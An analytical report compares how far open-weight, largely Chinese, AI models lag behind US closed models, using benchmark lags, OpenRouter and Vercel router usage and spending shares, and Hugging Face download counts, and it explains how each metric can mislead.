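| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | three simulated networks | most similar closed model | about 5 months |

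Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla also arrived at four months for Chinese models.

### Why the estimates differ

Private tests give longer lags than public ones, probably because developers train towards the public ones. But Ihle and colleagues' private figure may be somewhat too high, because it includes FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI paid for and has access to most of. If that access helped OpenAI's models, they crossed the thresholds too early and made the lag look longer.

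The lag also depends on the subject. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that human voters ranked K3 above every US model at building web pages. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, K3 scored about 39%, while some US models were close to 90%. Any single estimate of K3's lag therefore depends on how much weight each subject gets.

Estimates also depend on which models count as the frontier. Raschka dates Claude Fable 5's level of performance to 9 June, when Anthropic released the model to the public, which puts Amazon's Ergo 175 days behind on 1 December. If Mythos Preview was as strong as scaling01 estimates, Anthropic had reached that level by 7 April, and Ergo was 238 days behind. Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Mythos Preview since 24 February. Closed-weight companies often finish a model months before they sell it, partly because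 of safety tests, so lags based on release dates understate the gap in what companies can build, though this doesn't matter to someone choosing a model to use today.

A large jump by a closed model can widen the gap in points without changing the lag in months. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro was 199 points behind Opus 4.6, released in February, and 460 behind GPT-5.5, released a day before V4 Pro. The lag is about eight months in both cases because it depends only on when a closed model first reached V4 Pro's score of 800. A jump lengthens the lag later if open models take unusually long to match it. AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict how soon open models would match the large gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but its December result suggests that they took no longer than usual.

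### Perpetual catch-up or a closing gap

Every four to six months, a new open-weight model prompts claims that open models have never been so close to the frontier. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) found these claims overblown because the gap had stayed at about six months. Lambert, who builds open models and argues publicly for them, thought the most likely future lag was six to nine months. Closed models keep making new, more valuable kinds of work possible, and by the time open models can do that work, customers want something else. The essay dates from February, before the release of GLM-5.2 and K3.

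The view that the gap is closing became popular in July. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), US officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month lead until K3 was released. Artificial Analysis (2026) was more restrained, placing K3 level with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Cloutier and colleagues make the most detailed argument. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and test each era's models on benchmarks from that era. A closed-weight company opens each era with a leap, and the others then work out how it was done. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which began the reasoning era in September 2024, and 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5, which began the agent era in November 2025. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up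 halves with every era.

Three eras are too few to establish a rule, and the result depends on which model is counted as the first of an era. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same benchmarks, and open models took six months to match it, which is well over half of 8.5 months. The calculation also measures how long open models take to match the first model of an era, and by then the closed companies have released better ones.

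The gap has not narrowed steadily in measurements that use one method over several years. Epoch's estimate of the average lag rose from three months to four. Ihle and colleagues found that the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. On hacking tasks, AISI saw it shrink from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months by July 2026, then stay about the same. K3.1 Pro has the shortest lag on Raschka's chart, but K3, the previous Chinese flagship, was further behind than Llama 3.1 405B had been two years earlier. The evidence up to December fits a lag that fluctuates around a fairly stable level better than one that is disappearing.

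### Why the gap persists

US companies have more computing power, which would explain why they are ahead, but it's harder to explain why the gap isn't wider. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train V4 Pro and that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, although it labels the OpenAI figure speculative. If CAISI is right that the two models are about equally capable, DeepSeek reached that level eight months later with about a seventh of the computation. Lambert suggests that performance may rise only with the logarithm of computing power. Each tenfold increase would then bring the same gain, and a sevenfold advantage would bring less than that.

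Followers also save the cost of finding out what works. Chinese companies publish many of their methods and build on each other's. Lambert considers this an advantage over Silicon Valley, where engineers exchange secrets informally.

US export controls on advanced chips could widen the gap by slowing Chinese releases. EconoTimes reported in late November that limits on computing might delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 from November into 2027 and stretch the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to 12 or more. This is a forecast, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro only three months after K3. If no open-weight model beats K3.1 Pro before the end of January, its lag on Raschka's chart will reach five months even if US companies release nothing new.

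The most bitter dispute concerns distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has repeatedly said it traced such attempts to Chinese companies. In the autumn of 2026, according to a commentary on 凤凰网, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA acted against distillation, and OpenAI published its first report on its own countermeasures. Moonshot replied that K3's gains came from original architecture, including a new optimiser and new forms of attention, the mechanism that relates pieces of text to each other. That answers only part of the charge, because a new architecture can help a model learn more from its training data but doesn't show where the data came from.

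In July, UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 exploit tasks, while the strongest US models did so in 20 on average. This looked like evidence for distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* pointed out that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would not learn this skill. But Moonshot may also have trained K3 less on hacking, and K3.1 Pro then matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's new networks, which is hard to explain if Moonshot depended on the blocked answers.

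The 凤凰网 commentary argues that K3.1 Pro disproves the distillation theory, because Moonshot improved the model after Anthropic had tightened its defences. That doesn't settle the question, since Moonshot could have used material collected earlier. Lambert thinks that distillation explains much of the catch-up so far but matters less now that models improve mainly by practising tasks. But scaling01 notes that a stronger model can also grade a weaker model's practice. If Chinese companies do depend on US models, blocking distillation effectively should lengthen the lag over the next few releases. Tighter chip controls would also lengthen it, so the two causes will be hard to tell apart.

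## Reading router data

Customers can use an open-weight model for much of their work long before it matches the frontier, so a performance gap of several months is a poor guide to market share. The most detailed public records of use come from routers, which pass developers' requests on to the companies that run the models. OpenRouter publishes rankings and yearly studies, and Vercel publishes a monthly report on its own router, AI Gateway. During 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, began processing more than half of the tokens on both platforms, while US closed-weight models still accounted for most of the spending.

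### What a router records

For every request, OpenRouter logs the time, the model, the inference provider, the number of tokens in and out, and whether the model called a tool. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), by a team from OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, analysed log entries covering over 100 trillion tokens without access to any of the text. To find out what people use models for, OpenRouter runs a Google classifier on the first 1,000 characters of about 0.25% of requests. An agent's request usually opens with the harness's standing instructions, so those characters may include little of the actual task.

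A model group's token share is its tokens divided by all tokens on the platform. The count adds input and output, including the hidden reasoning that some models produce before they answer. A cached input token counts as much as an output token, although it costs customers far less. Spend share is the group's part of all money spent, and the two are linked by price:

spend share = token share × (group's average price / platform's average price)

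A group with 20% of the tokens at three times the average price therefore has 60% of the spending.

The platforms calculate spending differently. OpenRouter uses the rates its customers paid. Vercel multiplies tokens by list prices because some of its customers use their own accounts with the developers, so its figures don't reflect any discounts those customers have negotiated. Databricks, a data company with a similar service for large firms, also uses list prices. It charts closed-weight and open-weight models separately, so developers' percentages can't be compared between the two charts.

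### OpenRouter's record

Chinese open-weight models had as little as 1.2% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens in late 2024. They gained most of their share in the second half of 2025 and reached nearly 30% in some weeks. All open-weight models together had 31% in the first week of December 2025. This combined share fell back to 31% in March 2026, then more than doubled by the autumn.

| Period | Chinese open-weight | All open-weight |
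|---|---|---|
| Lowest week, late 2024 | 1.2% | not given |
| Average week, November 2024 to November 2025 | 13.0% | 26.7% |
| Best weeks of 2025 | nearly 30% | about a third |
| Week of 1 December 2025 | not given | 31% |
| Week of 9 November 2026 | not given | 73% |
| Week of 23 November 2026 | about 68% (estimate) | 78% |

The estimate in the last row combines two of OpenRouter's figures. Seven of the ten largest open-weight developers on the platform are Chinese, and they supplied 83% of open-weight tokens over the year and 87% in the last eight weeks. Multiplying 87% by the open-weight share of all tokens, 78%, gives 68% of all tokens.

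Closed-weight models lost share on OpenRouter even though their traffic grew. OpenRouter processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. Weekly traffic to closed-weight models rose 15-fold over that period, from about 3.7 trillion tokens to about 55 trillion, while traffic to open-weight models rose more than a hundredfold, from 1.7 trillion to 195 trillion.

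Yearly figures depend on how the analyst adds up the weeks. Aubakirova and colleagues averaged the weekly shares, which gives a quiet week the same weight as a busy one, and found Chinese open-weight models (13.0%) slightly behind open-weight models from other countries (13.7%). But Chinese developers had 69% of the total tokens of the ten largest open-weight developers over the same period. This share is higher partly because Chinese models did best late in the year, when the platform was busier, and partly because the list leaves out many small developers. Totals give busy weeks more weight. Nearly half of the tokens in OpenRouter's 2026 study arrived in the last eight full weeks, so its totals for the year mostly reflect the autumn. The Chinese developers' 83% for the year implies a little under 80% for the months before October.

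The leading open-weight developer changed within the year. DeepSeek's share of open-weight tokens fell to 17% in March, below MiniMax's, according to Zhang. DeepSeek released V4 Flash in late April, and its share was 65% by November. Meta's Llama models once had a third of open-weight tokens and now have less than 0.1%.

The kind of work changed too, which makes the 2025 and 2026 shares hard to compare. In 2025, just over half of all open-weight tokens went to roleplay, in which users write stories or talk to invented characters. For Chinese open-weight models, 33% of tokens went to roleplay and 39% to programming and technology combined. By November 2026, agents of all kinds sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens.

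### The same year in dollars

Closed-weight models accounted for 22% of the tokens on OpenRouter in late November but still almost three-quarters of the spending, which works out to roughly ten times as much per token as open-weight models. Total spending grew 8.4-fold between early January and late November. Even if closed-weight models had accounted for all spending in January, their revenue would have grown about sixfold.

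Software implementation, meaning the writing of code rather than planning or reviewing it, shows how far the two shares can diverge. In October and November, Claude Opus 5.5 processed 3.5% of the tokens in this category and took 27% of the spending. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 33% of the tokens. If the average OpenRouter prices that Zhang gives for the two models also hold for this category, 100 million tokens of implementation work divide up as follows:

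| | Tokens | Price per million | Spending | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.5 million | $0.59 | $2.07 | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33 million | $0.02 | $0.66 | 9% |
| All other models | 63.5 million | $0.08 | $4.92 | 64% |
| **Total** | 100 million | $0.077 | $7.65 | 100% |

The $7.65 total is calculated from Opus's $2.07, which is 27% of it. The other models' spending is the remainder. DeepSeek processed more than nine times as many tokens as Opus and earned about a third as much.

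Small amounts of expensive use have a large effect on spend share. If customers moved one million of the 100 million tokens from V4.1 Flash to Opus, Opus would rise from 27% to 32% of spending. Price cuts also affect spend share. If Anthropic halved the price of Opus and usage stayed the same, Opus's share would drop from 27% to 16%.

Anthropic's share of programming spending on OpenRouter fell from 76% at one point in January 2026 to 39% in November. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek together had 34% in November, up from 4% a year earlier. Anthropic's cuts to Opus prices lowered the cost of typical agent work by 36%. With everything else unchanged, a cut of that size would have reduced Anthropic's share to about 67%. Other companies also cut prices, which would have offset some of the effect, so most of the fall must come from customers using other models.

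Starting from January also makes the Chinese companies' advance look larger. Aubakirova and colleagues found that Anthropic had more than 60% of programming spending for most of 2025 and fell below 60% for the first time in the week of 17 November. Measured from that week, Anthropic lost about 20 points in a year rather than 37. The two studies may also define programming differently.

Neither share measures how much useful work a model did. Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026) found that the models with the highest benchmark scores tended to account for fewer tokens. It notes that developers may be choosing efficiently, or may be buying cheap tokens and leaving their users to deal with the mistakes. Zhang reports a similar pattern for November, when only two of the top ten models on Artificial Analysis' index, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, had more than 1% of OpenRouter's tokens.

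### Vercel's AI Gateway

Vercel's customers, mostly companies that build AI into their own products, moved in the same direction as OpenRouter's. Vercel's first monthly report, *AI Gateway production index*, showed Google leading in tokens and Anthropic in spending, with open-weight models at about a ninth of tokens. The June figures come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and the July figures from its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Kitson (2026) reported the August figures in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*.

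| Month in 2026 | Open-weight tokens | Open-weight spending | Anthropic spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11%, later 13% | under 4% | about 61% |
| June | 29% | just under 4% | 61% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 65% |
| August | 56% | 14% | 64% |

Between April and June, open-weight tokens nearly tripled but spending on them barely changed, because most of the new traffic went to DeepSeek's cheapest model. In July, spending more than doubled while tokens grew much less. Moonshot and Z.ai, with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, accounted for over 90% of the growth in spending. Their tokens cost more than eleven times as much as DeepSeek's. The open-weight share of spending can therefore rise because customers are buying more expensive open-weight models, even if the number of tokens barely changes.

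Anthropic took at least 61% of spending on Vercel in every month from December 2025 to August 2026. In July, it took more than 80% of the money spent on coding agents there, while DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the coding tokens. On OpenRouter, Anthropic's share of programming spending was 39% in November. The two programming figures are four months apart and the platforms have different customers, so comparing them does not show how much of the difference comes from time and how much from the kind of customer.

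The April figure was 11% in the July report and 13% in the September report. Vercel warns that it may revise earlier months as it completes its data or updates its methods. The revision is small compared with the rise to 56%, but month-to-month comparisons should use figures from the same report where possible.

### How much US companies use Chinese models

In the first half of 2025, US companies sent 4.5% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models. The share was above 30% in every week from 8 February 2026 until CNBC published the figures in July, and it peaked at 46%. It had averaged 11% over the 12 months before February, according to 许's summary of the CNBC report.

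The headline number counts tokens, and a few companies running agents around the clock can supply most of them, so it doesn't show what proportion of US companies use Chinese models. Vercel reported that in June, roughly one in eight of its enterprise customers had in production an open-weight model from any country, while open-weight models processed 29% of the tokens.

OpenRouter probably identifies US companies by their billing address, which is how Aubakirova and colleagues located users. A foreign subsidiary that pays through a US parent would then count as American, and a US team that pays through a reseller abroad would not. More than half of OpenRouter's use came from outside the United States in 2025, so the platform's overall shares are an even less reliable guide to US companies.

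OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, said Chinese open-weight models were "disproportionately heavy in agentic flows run by U.S. firms", Dataconomy reported. Agentic use inflates token counts more than any other kind of use.

### Agents rereading their context

Each time an agent resends the record of its work, the router counts all of it again. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record. After 100 steps, the record is 110,000 tokens long, but the router has counted 5.95 million tokens of input, about 54 times the length of the record.

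The token count rises faster than the number of steps. An agent that needs 150 steps for the same task, 50% more, sends 12.7 million tokens, which is more than twice as many. A less efficient model can therefore gain token share by taking more steps to finish. Token share can also rise because a harness sends more context or a model divides the same text into more tokens.

Rereading makes a group's share of tokens larger than its share of requests. In November, agentic keys made 21% of the requests on OpenRouter but sent 79% of the tokens. The average agentic request in October carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a human request. Agents' share of spending, 54%, is lower than their share of tokens because customers pay little for cached input.

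Request counts are a useful check on token counts, and CAISI has used OpenRouter's to measure how widely a model has spread. But they are also biased, because an agent may make a hundred requests to finish one task. The classification of keys is approximate too. OpenRouter scores each key from 0 to 1 on seven signals of its behavior and calls it agentic from 0.5 upwards, human below 0.25 and mixed in between. A developer who closely supervises a coding agent will usually count as an agent.

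### Free tokens

Developers and hosts sometimes offer a model for free for a while, and customers with large, unimportant jobs move to it. Their tokens count in full towards token share but add nothing to spending. In late 2025, Aubakirova and colleagues left the US company xAI out of a chart of programming use because it had offered its model for free for part of the period.

Free use is easiest to spot in the public rankings because OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* lists free and paid versions of a model separately. In early September 2026, the free versions of MiniMax M3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra ranked sixth and eighth. Together they processed 8.7 trillion tokens, 11% of the top ten's total. Both models are open-weight, so counting all tokens made the open-weight group look larger than counting only paid tokens would.

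Listing versions separately can also hide which model is used most. Tencent's Hy4 preview came first in the same ranking, with 14.7 trillion tokens. DeepSeek V4 Flash appeared twice, as an April version with 5.2 trillion tokens and a July version with 12.4 trillion. Together, the two versions would have ranked first.

OpenRouter's rankings also exclude requests that customers keep private. If companies that guard their data prefer certain models, the rankings will understate their use.

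### Weekly counts in the press

Chinese and international media often compare the weekly token use of Chinese and US models on OpenRouter. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) covers the week ending 22 November. The six Chinese models in the top nine processed 111.16 trillion tokens, and the three American models processed 19.21 trillion. This looks like an 85% share for the Chinese models.

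All models on OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens that week, though, so the nine models accounted for only 62% and the six Chinese ones for 53%. The article does not give the nationality of the models that processed the other 80 trillion, so the Chinese share could have been anywhere from 53% to 91%.

Week-to-week changes are even less reliable, because the models in the top nine change. Yicai Global reported that the Chinese models' combined volume fell 6.7%, or about 8 trillion tokens, from one week to the next. Yet the three largest Chinese models together gained about 9 trillion, and total traffic on the platform rose 8.2%. The combined volume of the other Chinese entries in the top nine must therefore have fallen by about 17 trillion. This could happen without any decline in the overall use of Chinese models if some models dropped out of the top nine or lost users to their own newer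 versions.

Totals can also differ between OpenRouter's own publications. Yicai Global's figures imply about 194 trillion tokens for the week of 9 November, while OpenRouter's annual study gives 182 trillion. Researchers who want to do their own count can download OpenRouter's ranking data, but only for the top 50 models each day. Those cover far more of the traffic than nine models do, but leave out the many little-used ones.

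### Country and openness

Treating "Chinese" and "open-weight" as the same thing distorts router shares. In late November, open-weight models from all countries had 78% of OpenRouter's tokens. Zhang's article first attributes nearly 80% to Chinese open-weight models, but later explains that Chinese companies supplied most but not all of the open-weight total. The better estimate for Chinese open-weight models is about 68%.

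The error can also go the other way. Aubakirova and colleagues attributed 70% of tokens in their study period to closed-weight models from outside China and 26.7% to open-weight models from all countries. The remaining 3% or so presumably went to Chinese closed-weight models. In an April 2026 snapshot, Codesota counted two such models, Qwen3.6 Plus and MiMo-V2-Pro, as open-weight, and calculated its shares from only the top nine models.

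Chinese closed-weight models may also explain an apparent mismatch in the March 2026 figures. Open-weight models, including some from the US, had fallen to 31% of all OpenRouter tokens, yet US companies were sending more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models every week. Either US companies used Chinese models more than other customers did, or some of their tokens went to closed-weight Chinese models. The published figures don't show which.

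For its token and spend shares, Vercel counts as open-weight only the traffic that goes to four Chinese developers serving their own models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. This leaves out Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen, as well as Kimi models that customers reach through another host. The count is conservative, as Vercel says, because it understates total open-weight use. It also understates Chinese open-weight use, but by less. The figure of one in eight enterprise customers uses a broader definition that includes the omitted models, so it covers more models than the 29% token share.

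### Launch spikes

Customers try new models as soon as they appear, so growth rates from the first weeks are a poor guide to lasting use. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and its daily tokens on Vercel grew about 50-fold by the end of the month. A Vercel executive told CNBC that daily tokens had grown 27-fold, and the number of customers 80-fold, in the first full week. All these multiples start from a base close to zero, so GLM-5.2's rank is more informative. It was eleventh on the platform in the last week of June and seventh on its best days.

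A new model's traffic also includes both new use and use transferred from older models in its family. Kimi K3 processed 82% of all Kimi tokens on Vercel by the last week of July, but the older Kimi models lost only a little traffic, so most of K3's tokens were new to the family. GLM-5.2 processed 76% of the GLM family's June tokens in about two weeks. Only a family's total matters when comparing Chinese and US models.

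Single-day readings can also mislead when shares are rising fast. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* cites an open-weight share on Vercel of 28.4% on 24 June and 62% on 22 August. The averages for those months were 29% and 56%, so using the August reading for the whole month would overstate the share by six percentage points.

Closed-weight models' shares also spike. Google's share of Vercel's tokens fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July, after a surge in personal-assistant traffic receded. On OpenRouter, Google's share of traffic to the four largest US closed-weight developers rose from 19% to 34% over two weeks in November, after the release of Gemini 4 Neon. A model can also disappear from the data for reasons unrelated to demand. US export controls took Claude Fable 5 offline from 12 June to 1 July, which probably contributed to the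 dip in Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel that month.

One large customer can also cause a spike. Aubakirova and colleagues traced a jump in tool use in May 2025 largely to a single account. A rise that lasts several months and appears on both OpenRouter and Vercel is much less likely to come from one customer, and the growth of open-weight tokens since spring 2026 meets both conditions.

### Customers who go directly to the developer

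OpenRouter's figures leave out customers' direct purchases from developers, use through the large cloud platforms, models that companies run on their own machines, and consumer apps such as ChatGPT. According to a16z's *State of AI*, OpenAI's own API processed about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, while all of OpenRouter processed about one trillion. Yet OpenAI had only about 8% of programming use on OpenRouter at the time.

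This omission probably makes closed-weight models look weaker than they are. A company that has settled on Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic and has little need for a router, and a developer with a monthly Claude subscription has a strong reason not to pay by the token. A company that uses an open-weight model often has dozens of hosts to choose from, and a router makes it easy to switch between them. Routers also attract customers who like to change models, so a shift towards cheaper models is likely to appear sooner and look larger in router data than elsewhere.

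Router data also omits some open-weight use. DeepSeek sells access directly, and firms such as Pegatron run GLM on their own hardware. Router data alone cannot correct the 78% and 56% token shares, because it excludes both this use and direct use of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

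## Reading download data

Companies that run open-weight models on their own machines do not show up in router data, but they normally have to download the models first, and Hugging Face counts downloads. By its counts, Chinese models overtook US ones in downloads during 2025. But published figures for the Chinese share of recent downloads range from 17% to more than 44%, and most of the downloads are of small models that do not compete with Claude or GPT-6.

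### What counts as a download

Hugging Face's public download figures include any request for a model's files, whether from a person or a program. If a company's test system fetches a small model 50 times a day to check that some software still works, it adds 1,500 downloads in a 30-day month, although nobody uses the model's answers. A company that downloads Kimi K3 once and runs it for 10,000 employees for a year adds one.

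*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's internal records, which count at most one download per user per model per day. Under that rule, the test system would add 30 downloads a month. Counts for old models were still far too high, because outdated software keeps loading them. For example, vLLM, a common program for running models, automatically downloads a small model called OPT-125M for its own tests. The paper's main results therefore include only downloads in the first year after a model's creation.

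The public counts have neither correction. all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that search software uses to compare sentences, had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarises the hub's summer report. That is 70% of the 2.2 billion downloads that Longpre and colleagues analysed for 851,000 models over five years. Of the 25 most downloaded models, 13 date from 2022 and none from 2026.

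The counts also miss a lot of use. They exclude downloads from other hubs, such as ModelScope, and cloud companies may serve many customers from one stored copy. ModelScope is Chinese, so the counts probably understate the use of Chinese models, mainly within China.

### The ATOM Report's count

Lambert and Brand's ATOM Report tracks about 1,500 text-generating models released after ChatGPT. It excludes image generators and embedding models such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2. To remove suspicious spikes, Lambert and Brand used the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of a model's daily download counts. If the middle half falls between 10,000 and 14,000, the range is 4,000. With their multiplier of 2.5, the usual form of the rule treats any day above 24,000 downloads (14,000 plus 2.5 times 4,000) as an outlier.

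They applied this filter only to data up to 10 July 2025. From August, they added unfiltered counts from their own daily records. Chinese models passed US ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025, very close to the switch, so the exact date is uncertain. The lead has since become much too large for that to matter:

| Developer's region | Downloads to March 2025 | Downloads to March 2026 | Added in the year | Share of added downloads |
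|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1,150 million | 1,053 million | 62% |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 546 million | 32% |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 98 million | 6% |

Qwen had 942 million of the 1,150 million Chinese downloads. All other Chinese developers together had about 208 million, less than a third of the US total. Qwen passed Meta's Llama in September 2025, with 325 million downloads to Llama's 324 million, and had almost twice as many by March 2026.

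Lambert and Brand also counted derivatives, which people make by adapting an existing model, for example by training it further on legal documents. Uploaders name the parent model in a label. They excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads and those that only convert a model to a file format for personal computers. Chinese models were the base of 10% of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026. Qwen alone was the base of 69% in February 2026, while Llama's share had fallen to 11% from a peak of 44% in August 2024.

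Lambert and Brand say Qwen became the most popular base as early as June 2024, but they attribute most of that month's jump to spam, and Llama led in the second half of the year. Qwen's lead is firmer from May 2025, when its share settled at 40% or more.

The total number of Qwen derivatives depends on the definition. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 in its spring report, or more than 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. Its summer report put the number at 151,448, growing by 180 to 210 a day, as quoted by Constellation Research. At that pace, the total would reach 171,000 to 177,000 by the end of November, which fits the "more than 170,000" that 凤凰网 reported from the autumn survey. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in August. Hugging Face's figure appears to include 28,531 conversions for personal computers, of which the Qwen team published only 54.

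### Who gets the credit for a copy

Many people download a model from an account that has compressed or converted it rather than from its developer. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026) traced each copy back to the original model and credited the download to that model's developer. By this count, Qwen's share of language-model downloads rose from 7% in July 2024 to 29% in September 2025 and 51% in September 2026. Meta's share, once 30%, had fallen to 4.6%. Its monthly downloads fell 19% over a year when the total grew 2.8-fold.

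Copies uploaded by other accounts made up 38% of Qwen's September downloads. Crediting the same downloads to the uploader instead of the original developer would cut Qwen's share from 51% to about 32%. The effect varies widely by developer, because copies made up 70% of Mistral's downloads but only 8% of OpenAI's.

The choice also affects comparisons between countries. Most of the open-weight models above 100 billion parameters that US organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese account of the summer report. Some were trained further, while others were only compressed or adjusted for particular chips. These models are American when counted by uploader and Chinese when counted by original developer.

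### Reconciling the headline shares

Longpre and colleagues found that, of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% and US developers had 15.8%. Unaffiliated users, who mostly have no recorded country, had 33.8%, and international or online groups had 23.8%. Hugging Face's spring report put China's share at 41% for the past year. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* dates that year from February 2025 to February 2026 and puts the US share at 36.5%.

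The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* puts China's share of downloads of popular new models at 44.2% and the US share at 27.9%. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) give China a similar share, over 45%, of 2025 downloads made within a year of a model's release. Both articles draw on research by Longpre and colleagues, but their numbers probably come from the research's public dashboard, which uses the hub's less precise public counts. The Decoder's figures imply about 6.1 billion downloads, nearly three times the number Longpre and colleagues counted over five years after removing repeated downloads.

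Leaving out downloads with no clear country makes three of the four shares easier to compare:

| Source of the figure | What it counts | China | US | China, known countries only | US, known countries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | models created August 2024 to August 2025; one download per user, model and day | 17.1% | 15.8% | 40% | 37% |
| Hugging Face, spring 2026 | downloads February 2025 to February 2026; treatment of unknown countries not stated | 41% | 36.5% | unclear | unclear |
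| The Decoder | first-year downloads in 2025; repeated pulls probably included | 44.2% | 27.9% | 56% | 35% |
| Lambert and Brand | about 1,500 language models, all downloads since November 2023 | 56% | 36% | 56% | 36% |
| Alibaba | Qwen only, 3 billion downloads on all platforms | no share | no share | no share | no share |

The 17.1% figure is low mainly because more than half of the downloads aren't attributed to a country. Without them, China's share is 40% (17.1 of the remaining 42.4 points). On this basis, the US share is between 35% and 37% wherever it can be calculated, while the Chinese share ranges from 40% to 56%. Repeated downloads of small Qwen models may account for part of that range, and the two higher figures also include months after August 2025, when Chinese models were gaining quickly.

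Alibaba's figure of 3 billion is a download count, so it can't be compared directly with the percentages. Rai's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) says Qwen reached it in six months. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) calls it a cumulative total across all platforms, including ModelScope. CCPIT is a Chinese trade body, and the article is republished from China Daily. Zhang Weilan's Global Times article, *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google* (2026), attributes the 3 billion to Hugging Face, whose own count for Qwen in 2026 was 2.045 billion.

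The 3 billion figure fits the other data better as a cumulative total than as a six-month gain. Lambert and Brand's figures imply that Qwen had at most about 790 million downloads before 2026. Adding Hugging Face's 2.045 billion gives about 2.8 billion, which leaves a plausible 0.2 billion of the 3 billion for other platforms, although the two counts may not cover the same models. If Qwen had gained 3 billion in six months, well over a billion would have had to come from outside Hugging Face.

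Qwen had 2.045 billion downloads on Hugging Face in 2026, about 5 times Google's 418 million and 9 times Meta's 227 million. News reports give Qwen a 7-fold and 13-fold lead by using the 3 billion figure instead, even though the Google and Meta numbers cover only Hugging Face in 2026.

### Mostly small models

Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of downloads in the ATOM Report. Models this small can run on an ordinary laptop, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Across the whole hub, which includes many tiny models that do not generate text, models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%.

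The small model Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct had 206.8 million downloads by 23 May 2026. The ten most downloaded models above 250 billion parameters had 119 million combined, led by DeepSeek-R1 with 24.8 million. Kimi K2.5 had 11.7 million. In February, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as all the models from Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI together.

This is partly because developers release many more small models than large ones. Lambert and Brand adjust for this by comparing median downloads among the ten most popular models in each size range. In their data, which Hugging Face cited in its spring report, the median for models with 1 to 9 billion parameters was only about four times the median for models with more than 100 billion.

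Qwen's half of all downloads is therefore weak evidence about competition with US closed-weight models. A company that replaces Claude with an open-weight model for difficult coding would choose something like GLM-5.3, and its single download would be negligible next to the millions for small models. Chinese developers also lead among the largest models, with eight of the ten most downloaded models above 250 billion parameters and 79% of those ten models' downloads. The other two were versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from 2024. DeepSeek leads this class with 47% of tracked downloads, and it is also much more prominent in OpenRouter's data than in download totals.

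### Correcting for size and age

To compare a new large model fairly with an old small one, Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM). It divides a model's downloads by those of the tenth-placed model in the same size class at the same number of days after release:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

D is the number of downloads of model m after t days, and C₁₀ is the cutoff for a place in the top ten of its size class b. A score above 1 means the model is ahead of the cutoff. The tenth place is steadier than the average, which one very popular model can raise tenfold. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days. The cutoff for models of 1 to 5 billion parameters was 500,000, so the model scored 4.8.

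| Model | Country | Size class (parameters) | RAM, 7 days | RAM, 30 days | RAM, 90 days | Downloads, 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | US | 100–250 billion | 19.2 | 13.1 | 21.7 | 10.3 million |
| Nemotron 3 Super | US | 100–250 billion | 17.0 | 14.9 | not yet reached | not yet reached |
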